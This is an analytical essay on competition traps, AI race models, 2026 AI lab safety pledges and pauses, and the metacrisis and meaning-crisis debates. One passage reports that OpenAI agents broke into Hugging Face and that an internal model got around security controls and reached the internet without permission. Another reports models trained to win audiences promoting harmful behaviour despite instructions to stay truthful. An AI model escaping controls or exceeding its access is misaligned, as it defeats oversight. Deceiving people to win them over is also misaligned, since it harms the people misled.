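The Church's history is also evidence on whether shared belief restrains technology. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Nearly every ruler in western Europe then accepted the Church's authority, but their armies went on using both weapons. Richard I of England, a crusader who died of a crossbow wound in 1199, employed crossbowmen in large numbers.

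## Can competition force people to build what none of them wants?

Richard I may have had a practical reason to ignore the Church's ban on crossbows. A king who obeyed it would have faced enemies who still used them. Everyone might have been safer without the weapon, but nobody could gain by giving it up alone. This is the competition premise in its simplest form. Its formal theory is fairly recent.

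### From the pasture to Moloch

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin began *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with nuclear weapons. He quoted two scientists who had concluded that both sides in the arms race were gaining military power and losing security, and that no technical solution existed. He then described a pasture open to everyone, an example he took from an 1833 pamphlet. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing.

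Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does damage worth 2. The owner gains 1 and bears only a tenth of the damage, or 0.2, so he adds the cow. When all ten do the same, each gains 1 and loses 2. They end up worse off only because the damage is larger than the gain. Hardin's own figures, a gain of nearly 1 and total damage of 1, would leave the herdsmen about where they started.

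Hardin thought appealing to conscience was useless, because the people who responded would lose out to those who did not. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. His main target was the freedom to have children, which he thought would ruin everyone. But since 1968 the world's fertility rate has fallen from about five children per woman to little more than two, in most countries without compulsion. Hardin's comparison with herders adding cows to an open pasture fits families poorly, because parents pay much of the cost of their own children.

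In 2014 the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander extended the idea in an online essay, "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg had used the name in a poem about the cruelty of modern cities. Alexander used it for systems that everyone inside hates but nobody can leave. He gave fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops, cancer and bad statistical habits among scientists. In his general description, one competitor finds a way to get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and the others have to do the same or disappear, so they end up losing what they valued without anyone being ahead.

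Alexander also asked why such traps had not already ruined everything. He thought four things held them back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. A coffee plantation, for example, cannot cut wages too far or its pickers will leave. But if someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to offer the pickers anything. He concluded that technology weakens every restraint except coordination. This is one of the clearest arguments that the power premise and the competition premise reinforce each other. He also saw that a government strong enough to end every trap might be a tyranny, the problem that Schmachtenberger's "third attractor" is meant to solve.

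The fourteen examples probably involve more than one mechanism. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, says they have no common dynamic, and separates perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection. Cancer cells multiply faster than their neighbours without choosing anything, while Alexander thought scientists would gladly choose better statistics if everyone else did.

These differences affect the remedy. If scientists only need to know that others will switch, a few leading journals could solve the problem by announcing a date for the switch. Herdsmen would still be tempted to cheat after such an announcement, so they need a rule and someone to enforce it.

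Alexander's example of farming also shows that a trap can take a long time to have its full effect. He argued that farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, though hunting may have been the better life, and that population growth then pushes people towards bare subsistence. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on a history blog, accepts that farmers often displaced other peoples by force, but points out that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began. Humanity as a whole therefore never reached that limit, although population growth did strain resources in some regions.

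### Two laboratories

An invented example shows when a trap exists. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from the first AI system that can do most office work. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. Each laboratory's expected winnings are therefore 98 per cent of 50, or 49.

If only one laboratory goes fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent. The fast laboratory then has an expected payoff of 72, and the cautious one 18. If both go fast, they are again equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, so each has an expected payoff of 40.

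| A laboratory's choice | Its expected value if the rival is cautious | Its expected value if the rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 49 | 18 |
| Fast | 72 | 40 |

A laboratory does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each ends up with 40 instead of 49, at ten times the risk of disaster.

So far, a laboratory loses only the prize if there is a disaster. Suppose each laboratory also suffers a loss *L*, through lawsuits, lost customers or harm to its own staff. Against a cautious rival, caution is now worth 49 − 0.02*L* and speed is worth 72 − 0.1*L*, so caution is better if *L* is above 287.5. Against a fast rival, caution is worth 18 − 0.1*L* and speed is worth 40 − 0.2*L*, so caution is better if *L* is above 220.

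If *L* is above 287.5, each laboratory does better by being cautious, whatever its rival does, and there is no trap. If *L* is below 220, each does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, and the trap holds. Between 220 and 287.5, each laboratory prefers to go fast if its rival holds back, but to slow down if its rival goes fast. The danger in that range is that each tries to convince the other that it will never slow down.

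*L* counts only what the laboratory would lose, which may be much less than the public would lose. A law that made companies pay for disasters would raise *L*, but no court can collect more than a company owns. If the directors think each chance of disaster is only a tenth as large, *L* must be above about 3,660 for caution to always be better. Two companies facing the same danger may therefore behave differently because only one believes in it.

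*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, says that he assumes completely selfish people and that making them 95 per cent selfish would change a great deal. In the original example, without *L*, caring slightly about the rival would change nothing. A laboratory would have to value its rival's gains about 74 per cent as much as its own before caution was always better. But caring slightly about the public could be enough. If the public would lose 10,000 in a disaster, and the directors count a twentieth of that as their own loss, *L* is 500 and caution is always better. Directors who believe that the danger is enormous, and that their own restraint would reduce it, can therefore be mostly selfish and still have reason to hold back.

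They might still lose their jobs or their investors. Wilberg makes this kind of selection his main model in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. Suppose many laboratories compete in random pairs with the payoffs in the table, and investors move their money to the more successful ones. If a share *x* of the laboratories is cautious, the fast ones earn 22 + *x* more on average. The cautious share then shrinks at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*)(22 + *x*) until none are left, even if no director changes her mind. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so a few patient investors could prevent this outcome.

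### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Real laboratories can choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for this by letting each of *n* teams pick a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards one another, ranging from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

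Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it also loses ε/*n*, because the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a higher μ increases it.

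Information usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows every team's. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

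The paper's summary states as a general rule that more information about capabilities raises the risk, but the full results include exceptions. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk of disaster for two teams is 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

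Nobody knows the value of μ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, which require information because each side has to check that the other is complying. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry, warns that teams who hear that ignorance is safer may become secretive, making it harder for them to trust one another.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

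The best recent evidence for the trap comes from Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

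This is what one would expect from a cautious company in a trap, but a company that only wanted the prize could say the same things. Anthropic's argument also goes further than the two-laboratory example. Suppose that when the careful laboratory holds back, the chance of disaster rises to 25 per cent, because the careless one now sets the standard for everyone. Holding back is then worth 15 − 0.25*L* and going fast is worth 40 − 0.2*L*, so going fast is always the better choice, and its advantage grows with the size of the loss. The argument depends on whether having the careful company in front makes the others safer, and Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that.

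The post *“Moloch's bargain”?* quotes the summary of an experiment by Batu El and James Zou that shows how competition can affect AI systems themselves. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In one test, this training increased the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3 per cent, and such problems appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment shows what happens when developers reward a model only for winning, but not that competition forces any company to train models that way.

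Other events in 2026 count against the strongest version of the trap, in which no company can risk slowing down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". One commentator quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier* compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Another admitted that he had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

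Statements are easy to make, and the companies had reasons not to act on theirs. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. But two companies accepted some delay. One was OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

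On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

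OpenAI's pause may not have required any cooperation. An accident makes the possible loss easier to believe, so a company may slow down for its own sake, as a laboratory in the example does when *L* is high. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, though a six-week delay may do a leading company little harm. The commitment Anthropic dropped in February was much more demanding, because it could have stopped development for as long as the protections were missing. The evidence from 2026 therefore fits a limited trap, in which companies can accept short delays but do not trust one another enough to promise an open-ended stop.

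There is also a less generous explanation. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that a general pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions, since the revenue would continue. Amodei now wants federal law to require risk assessments and outside audits, and argues that only law can make everyone comply. A company trapped by competition would probably support a binding rule, but a leading company might also support one that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals.

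### When rivals have held back

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests and fisheries whose users had avoided Hardin's tragedy. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of the fines, so he had a reason to look for offenders.

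Ostrom found that such arrangements tended to last where everyone knew who had the right to use the resource and the users helped to make the rules. Users also needed to notice cheating, punish it lightly at first and settle disputes easily. Hardin was therefore right that most commons need rules, but wrong to suppose that open access was their normal condition. Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, where trawlers, small boats and tourist charters competed for the same fish and no group could set limits for the others.

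States are harder to govern than villagers, because no official can fine them all. Yet governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and later agreed to end production almost completely. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes.

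The United States was hardly in a trap, because its officials estimated that the cuts would save it far more than they cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

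Cooperation in these cases depended on people being able to detect and punish cheating. It also helped that they expected to deal with one another again. Suppose the two laboratories compete for a series of prizes, a disaster spoils only one round, and each will go fast for ever if the other breaks an agreement to be cautious. Breaking the agreement yields 72 once and 40 in every later round, instead of 49 each time. With no further loss *L*, a laboratory does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least 23/32, or about 72 per cent. Anyone who believes that the first very powerful AI system will settle the whole contest expects no later round, and so has much less reason to keep the agreement.

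AI companies meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, and their largest data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see the smaller experiments that Anthropic continued during its delay. Companies also have no substitute for powerful AI that would bring most of the profit with little of the danger. In December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so missing these dates would not break any law.

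## What is the metacrisis, and does its argument hold together?

A binding law might stop AI companies from racing one another, but some writers on the metacrisis expect another race would soon replace that one. They agree that the main global crises share underlying causes but disagree about what those causes are, partly because several groups of writers came up with the word "metacrisis" separately.

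### Where the word came from

The economist David Lane and the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw may have been the first to use the word in this broad sense. *Metacrisis* quotes their 2011 paper, which traced the financial, energy and climate crises to the way society organises innovation. Van der Leeuw (2011), in *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change*, wrote that innovation had caused the threat to sustainability, yet people needed more innovation to escape it. *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, a University of Lausanne project description, presents innovation as a loop in which new products change how people live and so create new needs. Cars, for example, allowed people to live far from shops, which they then needed cars to reach. A speaker in Integral Leadership Review's *The Cybernetics of Crisis and the Challenge of Sustainability* also called the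 crisis of sustainability a "meta-crisis", so more than one person may have coined the word.

In 2015 the term "metacrisis" appeared in *Metatheory for the Twenty-First Century*, a volume that brought together two schools of philosophy. Critical realists, who followed the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar, looked for hidden mechanisms beneath visible events. Integral theorists, who followed the American writer Ken Wilber, sorted phenomena by whether they were inner or outer, individual or collective. The editors preferred "metacrisis" to "polycrisis" because they wanted to include the beliefs and states of mind that people bring to wars, recessions and droughts.

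The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism" in *The Politics of Virtue* (2016). They argued that liberals imagine people as separate individuals, and so replace the search for mutual recognition with the pursuit of wealth, power and pleasure. In their view, this causes economic instability, social disorder and ecological devastation, and the cure is a return to virtue, community and religion.

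Zak Stein, an American philosopher of education who wrote a chapter for the 2015 volume, argued in "Education Is the Metacrisis" (2022) that the most pressing problems are in people's minds and souls. He uses "education" to mean everything one generation passes on to the next. He thinks this is failing in four ways: people cannot agree on what is true, lack the skills to deal with their problems, distrust their institutions and do not know what their efforts are for. His claim about skills has some support. When the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, tested adults' literacy around 2023, only Finland and Denmark had clearly improved over the previous decade. But a recent decline in reading cannot explain dangers that already existed in 1960, when most adults had far less schooling.

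Rowson doubted that anyone could map the whole situation. In "Tasting the Pickle" (2021), he described emotional, educational and spiritual sides to the metacrisis, and a problem of knowledge, that "the territory is full of maps".

Schmachtenberger, who founded the Consilience Project, a publishing venture, with Stein, adopted the word but put more weight on incentives, probably under the influence of Alexander's essay on Moloch. Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study energy and now hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, is close to him. Hagens compares the world economy to a superorganism that turns energy and materials into profit without anyone directing it. In a podcast episode with Schmachtenberger, *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), he said that energy efficiency had risen by 36 per cent since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63 per cent. He regards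 this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more energy because efficiency makes it cheaper to use. But world population grew by about half in the same period, so energy use per person rose by less than a tenth.

### Schmachtenberger's argument

Schmachtenberger has given the argument in short texts and in many hours of talks. Its main steps are these:

1. People, companies and states compete in ways that let one side gain at the expense of the others or of nature.
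2. Technology removes the natural limits on how much harm such competition can do.
3. Rivals copy any technology that gives an advantage, so nobody can safely refuse it and everyone's power grows.
4. Meanwhile industry turns forests and soils, which can repair themselves, into buildings and machines, which cannot, and so uses up the natural systems it depends on.
5. These processes generate almost all the catastrophic risks that humans create, so a government that removes one risk only gains time before the next.
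6. Without control, civilisation tends towards breakdown. With enough central control to prevent breakdown, it tends towards tyranny.
7. People therefore need a "third attractor", a way of coordinating that avoids both. An attractor is a condition towards which a system tends to move.

He explains the second step in the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. A mutation may make lions slightly faster, but similar mutations make gazelles faster too, so neither species gets far ahead. If lions suddenly became a thousand times faster, they would eat every gazelle and then starve. Human hunters and fishing fleets improve through invention, and their prey cannot keep up.

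For the third step, Schmachtenberger told Hagens a story about the plough. He said it had not happened exactly this way anywhere. One people reveres the buffalo and refuses to castrate and whip it for ploughing. Its neighbours plough, grow more food, raise more children and eventually win any war between them. Schmachtenberger says the plough has then become "obligate".

The Amish, whom Schmachtenberger mentions as an extreme case of refusing technology, show that this is not always so. Their North American population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000 now, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay. He could reply that the Amish survive because the United States has an army that uses modern technology. That is true, but it means a law-abiding society can protect groups that refuse a technology, at least while the whole society does not have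 to refuse it.

Schmachtenberger thinks AI speeds up the whole process, because people can apply it to almost any goal, including war and the design of better AI. For example, a system that helps doctors cure cancer may also help someone make a biological weapon. He accepts that technology could serve better purposes, and thinks Facebook would have turned out differently if it had not depended on advertising.

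Rutt, a former technology executive, asked Schmachtenberger whether ordinary regulation might be enough. He suggested a carbon tax starting at $50 a ton and reaching $200 after fifteen years, with a matching tariff on imports from countries that did not tax carbon. Schmachtenberger said such a solution was formally impossible, because other countries would go on buying the untaxed goods and companies that lost money would finance politicians who promised to repeal the tax.

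These are real difficulties, but Europe has since tried something similar. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, partly to spare its exporters the charge. It is too early to know how much these measures will reduce emissions.

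### Incentives or culture?

Schmachtenberger debated John Vervaeke and Iain McGilchrist in 2023. They put more weight on psychology, while he doubted that a wiser culture would help much as long as selfish competitors win. Rowson replies to such arguments by pointing to the villagers Ostrom studied, who he thinks needed trust, shared knowledge and a sense of purpose to solve their collective problems.

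One of Schmachtenberger's examples supports Rowson. He told Hagens that the Jewish Sabbath stopped a multipolar trap. If some people worked seven days a week, they would get ahead, and others would have to give up time with their families to keep up. A religious law with severe penalties let everyone rest on the same day. Germany still has a mild version of such a law, which keeps most shops shut on Sundays. In 2009, after churches complained, its constitutional court struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. Secular trade unions also support the closing rule. Belief and legal enforcement have both helped to preserve it, although Germans can now order from online shops on Sundays.

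Schmachtenberger also considers culture. The blog post *What Might Have Been* quotes him as concluding in the 2023 talk that "human intelligence, unbound by wisdom" is the cause of the metacrisis. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom as a view of the whole that includes restraint. His position is therefore closer to Stein's than his discussion of game theory suggests.

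Nicholas Hedlund, one of the 2015 editors, says the causes lie in psychology, culture, biology and society. This is probably true, but it makes a metacrisis hard to distinguish from a polycrisis, in which Lawrence and colleagues already allow cultural changes to interact with economic and political ones. The word "metacrisis" adds something only if one or a few causes lie behind the rest.

### What a shared cause would change

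An invented example shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose civilisation faces five independent hazards, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 0.38 per cent.

Now suppose that the hazards share a driver, such as intense hostility between great powers, which makes one decade in ten a bad one. In a bad decade each hazard has an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and in any other decade the chance is 1 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but catastrophes are now more likely to occur in the same decade.

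| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade | Chance of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent hazards | 9.6% | 0.38% |
| Same average risk, with a shared driver | 8.8% | 1.05% |
| Shared driver removed | 4.9% | 0.10% |

Removing the driver nearly halves the chance of a catastrophe. This reduces the risk more than eliminating two of the five hazards, which would leave a chance of 5.6 per cent. If such a driver exists and people can remove it, Schmachtenberger is right that they should put much more effort into doing so.

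But the history of catastrophes could hardly show whether the driver exists. The chance of at least one catastrophe is almost the same with or without it, and even with it, two would fall in the same decade only about once in 950 years. The fact that other problems remain after one is solved does not show whether it exists either, because even if the five hazards are independent, eliminating one still leaves a 7.8 per cent chance of catastrophe each decade.

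Better evidence would come from a period when the supposed driver weakened. The end of the Cold War greatly reduced the rivalry between the superpowers, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990. Schmachtenberger offered an explanation for this kind of pattern in a later conversation on The Jim Rutt Show. He said that trade after 1945 made war between major powers less profitable and let all of them grow richer, until their growth began to exceed what the planet could bear. On that account, cooperation reduced the danger of war but increased the danger to the environment.

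Companies and countries still competed throughout this period, so rivalry may have contributed to both dangers. But a treaty that ended every arms race would not necessarily reduce emissions, and a richer, more peaceful world might burn more fuel. The dangers seem more likely to have several causes, with different remedies, than a single cause.

A shared cause also has to be something that people can remove. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire brigades do not try to remove oxygen from people's homes. Schmachtenberger identifies nation states and private balance sheets as foundations of rivalry, and he told Rutt that he knew of no solution that kept private property. He compared a good society to a body, whose organs share what they need instead of hoarding it. But cells cooperate largely because they have almost the same genes and most of them cannot have descendants outside the body,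 and citizens do not have this reason to put the whole before themselves.

### Breakdown or surveillance

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom reached a dilemma similar to Schmachtenberger's sixth step. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. If physicists had discovered how to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, he argued, a few people would probably have destroyed cities, even if almost everyone had behaved well.

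Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. States can't reliably prevent crimes that individuals plan in secret, and no authority can make all states cooperate. People also have such varied motives that some would use almost any weapon. Bostrom thought nobody could be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim that it was true.

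He then considered what might save a vulnerable world, including surveillance of everyone. He imagined people wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while computers checked for signs that someone was making a weapon and alerted officers. He acknowledged that such a system could support a tyranny, but thought it might still be necessary if the alternative was destruction.

Schmachtenberger also worries about small groups with powerful weapons, but he regards total surveillance as a second way to fail. Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) describes such surveillance as one of the two most likely outcomes of growing technological power. Benjamin Life, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, adds that the obvious way to prevent each outcome makes the other more likely. For example,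 a government that fears home-made viruses may monitor every biologist, and a later government that fears tyranny may dismantle the monitoring.

Schmachtenberger predicts that China's strategy of close surveillance will fail because central control produces too little innovation to keep up with changing conditions. So far China has kept up well in some industries, and makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. This objection is even weaker against Bostrom's version, a single world government, because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

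Schmachtenberger prefers the way people in a village notice one another. A young man who is becoming dangerous cannot easily withdraw from view, and his neighbours may help him before he harms anyone. He accepts that this is a form of surveillance, but thinks it is healthy if people do it out of care. Villages can also be cruel to people who are merely different, and a close community may itself be the danger. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, housed many members in communes and tightly controlled their lives.

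### Can anything count against it?

The most serious objection to Schmachtenberger's theory is that nothing could refute it. He told Rutt he could prove that a few generator functions lie behind every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take too long. His written outline, Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, makes the claim only about "[almost] all" such risks, and lists volcanoes, solar storms and objects from space among the dangers. Rivalry hardly causes these, though technology can make their effects worse.

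An earlier text on Civilization Emerging limits the claim to risks that humans create and gives two generator functions. The first corresponds roughly to steps one to three above, and the second to step four. In his conversation with Rutt, Schmachtenberger added a third, which is that people solve narrow problems in ways that create larger ones, as when cars rid cities of horse manure but contributed to climate change. But nearly every human-made disaster involves people who compete, use something up or fail to foresee the consequences. The list is hard to refute because it is too broad to pick out any one driver.

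The Soviet Union is a hard case for the part of the theory that blames private property. It abolished private ownership of land and industry, then diverted so much river water to cotton fields that the Aral Sea lost most of its water. A defender can reply that Soviet planners were competing with the West. But if growing cotton counts as rivalry, it is hard to think of a government policy that would not.

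A better defence is that researchers can test the theory in parts. They can study whether a particular group of fishing fleets or AI companies is in a trap, and whether changing the incentives would free it. Such studies could show that many traps exist and that some have similar remedies. Those findings would support Schmachtenberger's advice about incentives, but they would not show that there is one metacrisis.

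Another objection is that the theory is too general to act on. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* responds by recommending more research on how a small group might use AI to seize power, and on AI tools that help citizens deliberate. Its examples include Taiwan, where in 2015 officials invited people to vote online on one another's statements about the taxi company Uber. The software showed which statements had support from opposing camps, and the government used the results when it wrote rules on licences and insurance. The method is useful, but a dispute over taxis within one democracy is much easier to settle than an arms race between states.

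The advice about preventing seizures of power is valuable even if the hazards have no common cause. For instance, a government could require inspections of every large data centre to prevent dangerous AI, but it would then need to stop a later leader from using the inspectors against political opponents.

Rutt also argued that if nobody can predict how a complex society will respond to change, nobody can know that a complete redesign will make it better. Schmachtenberger's third generator function makes this problem worse, because a new civilisation would be the largest solution anyone had ever attempted. Schmachtenberger answers that people need a better basis for making choices before they have so much power. That may be right, but it gives a government no way to decide which change to try first or to notice early that the change was a mistake.

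The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff distrusts the circle in which such ideas spread. In *What's a Meta For?*, Rushkoff (2022) describes it as a group of mostly white men who appear on each other's podcasts and promise a new stage of civilisation. He criticises Schmachtenberger's associate Jordan Hall, though he does not name Schmachtenberger himself. Hall has promoted "Game B", a proposed successor to present society, which he said he could not define in any finite set of statements. Rushkoff objects that people who wait for such a leap can ignore those suffering now, and he prefers gradual change with care for the most vulnerable.

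He also complains that these thinkers take ideas from many cultures and leave behind the people who produced them. Schmachtenberger's talk with Hagens gives this complaint some support, because it includes a story in which a sabre-toothed cat hands responsibility for the living world to the first toolmakers. Schmachtenberger says he heard the story from a friend, and attributes it to "many of the indigenous cultures" without naming one. But in the same talk he says accounts of progress leave out conquered peoples and workers in mines, so he does not simply overlook the vulnerable.

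The race and sex of the speakers do not show whether their arguments are sound, although a wider group might notice other harms. Rushkoff is also unfair when he blames this kind of thinking for Neom, a planned city in the Saudi desert. He says its developers forced 20,000 Bedouin from their land, but Neom is a Saudi state project, and American podcasts had little influence on it. His question about who will suffer is still worth asking about any new civilisation. Nobody can answer it for Game B, because Hall will not say what Game B is.

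## Is there a crisis of meaning, and does technology cause it?

Writers who trace the metacrisis to culture often have in mind what John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, calls the meaning crisis. He argues that modern societies have lost the practices and beliefs that made life seem worthwhile. He set out the idea in fifty online lectures in 2019 and later in Mastropietro and Vervaeke's *Awakening From the Meaning Crisis* (2024). People who use the phrase tend to claim that meaning is low, that it is falling, and that technology lowers it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because meaning could be high and falling, or low for reasons unrelated to technology.

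### Vervaeke and the lost practices

Vervaeke starts from the problem of how people direct their attention to what matters without first considering everything else. A driver at a junction, for example, has to notice the cyclist and ignore the shop fronts, and has no time to check whether each object is important. Vervaeke calls this ability relevance realisation, and thinks it also lets people deceive themselves. A man who believes his colleagues despise him notices every unanswered greeting and forgets the invitations to lunch, so his belief seems better supported each day.

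In an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, John Vervaeke says that something gives a person's life meaning when she feels connected to it, it matters to her, and she makes some difference to it. He distinguishes a permanent threat to this connection, already found in the complaint in Ecclesiastes that all is vanity, from a historical one. Europeans used to train their attention through prayer, ritual and philosophical exercises, and a religious picture of the cosmos explained why these were worth doing. Vervaeke argues that the Reformation and the scientific revolution broke up this arrangement and left mainly a set of statements to believe or reject.

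Vervaeke published the theory of attention with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards in a peer-reviewed journal in 2012. The theory addresses a problem that AI researchers have recognised since the 1960s. But it applies to minds in any century, so it cannot show that modern people have lost something.

In *The Four Horsemen of the Zombie Apocalypse*, Vervaeke, Mastropietro and Miscevic (2017) offer what they call converging evidence of a crisis of meaning, and treat the popularity of zombie stories as a symptom. Such evidence is easy to collect, but it is hard to judge how strongly it supports the claim. For example, the share of American adults who meditate rose from about 4 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in 2017. Vervaeke can take this as a sign that people hunger for the old practices, but it could equally mean that they are recovering them.

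### McGilchrist and the two halves of the brain

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist looks for the cause in the brain. He accepts that both hemispheres take part in everything people do, but argues that they pay different kinds of attention because animals need both at once, as University of Oxford's *The Master and his Emissary* (2011) summarises his view. A chick, for example, has to look closely to tell grain from grit while also watching for hawks. McGilchrist attributes close, grasping attention to the left hemisphere and broad attention to the right, which he also credits with understanding context and what people leave unsaid.

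He argues that the right hemisphere should be the master and the left its servant, but that in the modern West the servant has taken over. *Divided brain divided world* (Malik, 2013) describes the resulting world as one in which people replace knowledge with information and find wisdom too vague to be real. Prospect illustrates the idea with Charles Darwin, who lost all pleasure in poetry as his research progressed and felt his mind had become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws".

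Neurologists do not dispute that the hemispheres differ. A review in Australian Book Review cites patients who have had a stroke on one side and others whose hemispheres are disconnected. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people leave the food on the left side of their plate. Patients with disconnected hemispheres, however, show few outward signs of it. In 2013, Jared Nielsen and colleagues examined scans of more than 1,000 people and found no sign that individuals rely more on one hemisphere overall. This refutes the popular idea of "left-brained" people, which McGilchrist does not hold. Michael Spezio tested McGilchrist's own claims against pooled imaging studies in 2019 and found little support for them.

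The physician and philosopher Ray Tallis objected that McGilchrist's thesis is itself highly systematic, which is what the left hemisphere is supposed to produce. The philosopher Owen Flanagan wrote a hostile review. In a reply that appears in *Split brain split views debating Iain McGilchrist* (Malik, 2013), McGilchrist accuses Flanagan of not engaging with the science and of mixing up which hemisphere was the master.

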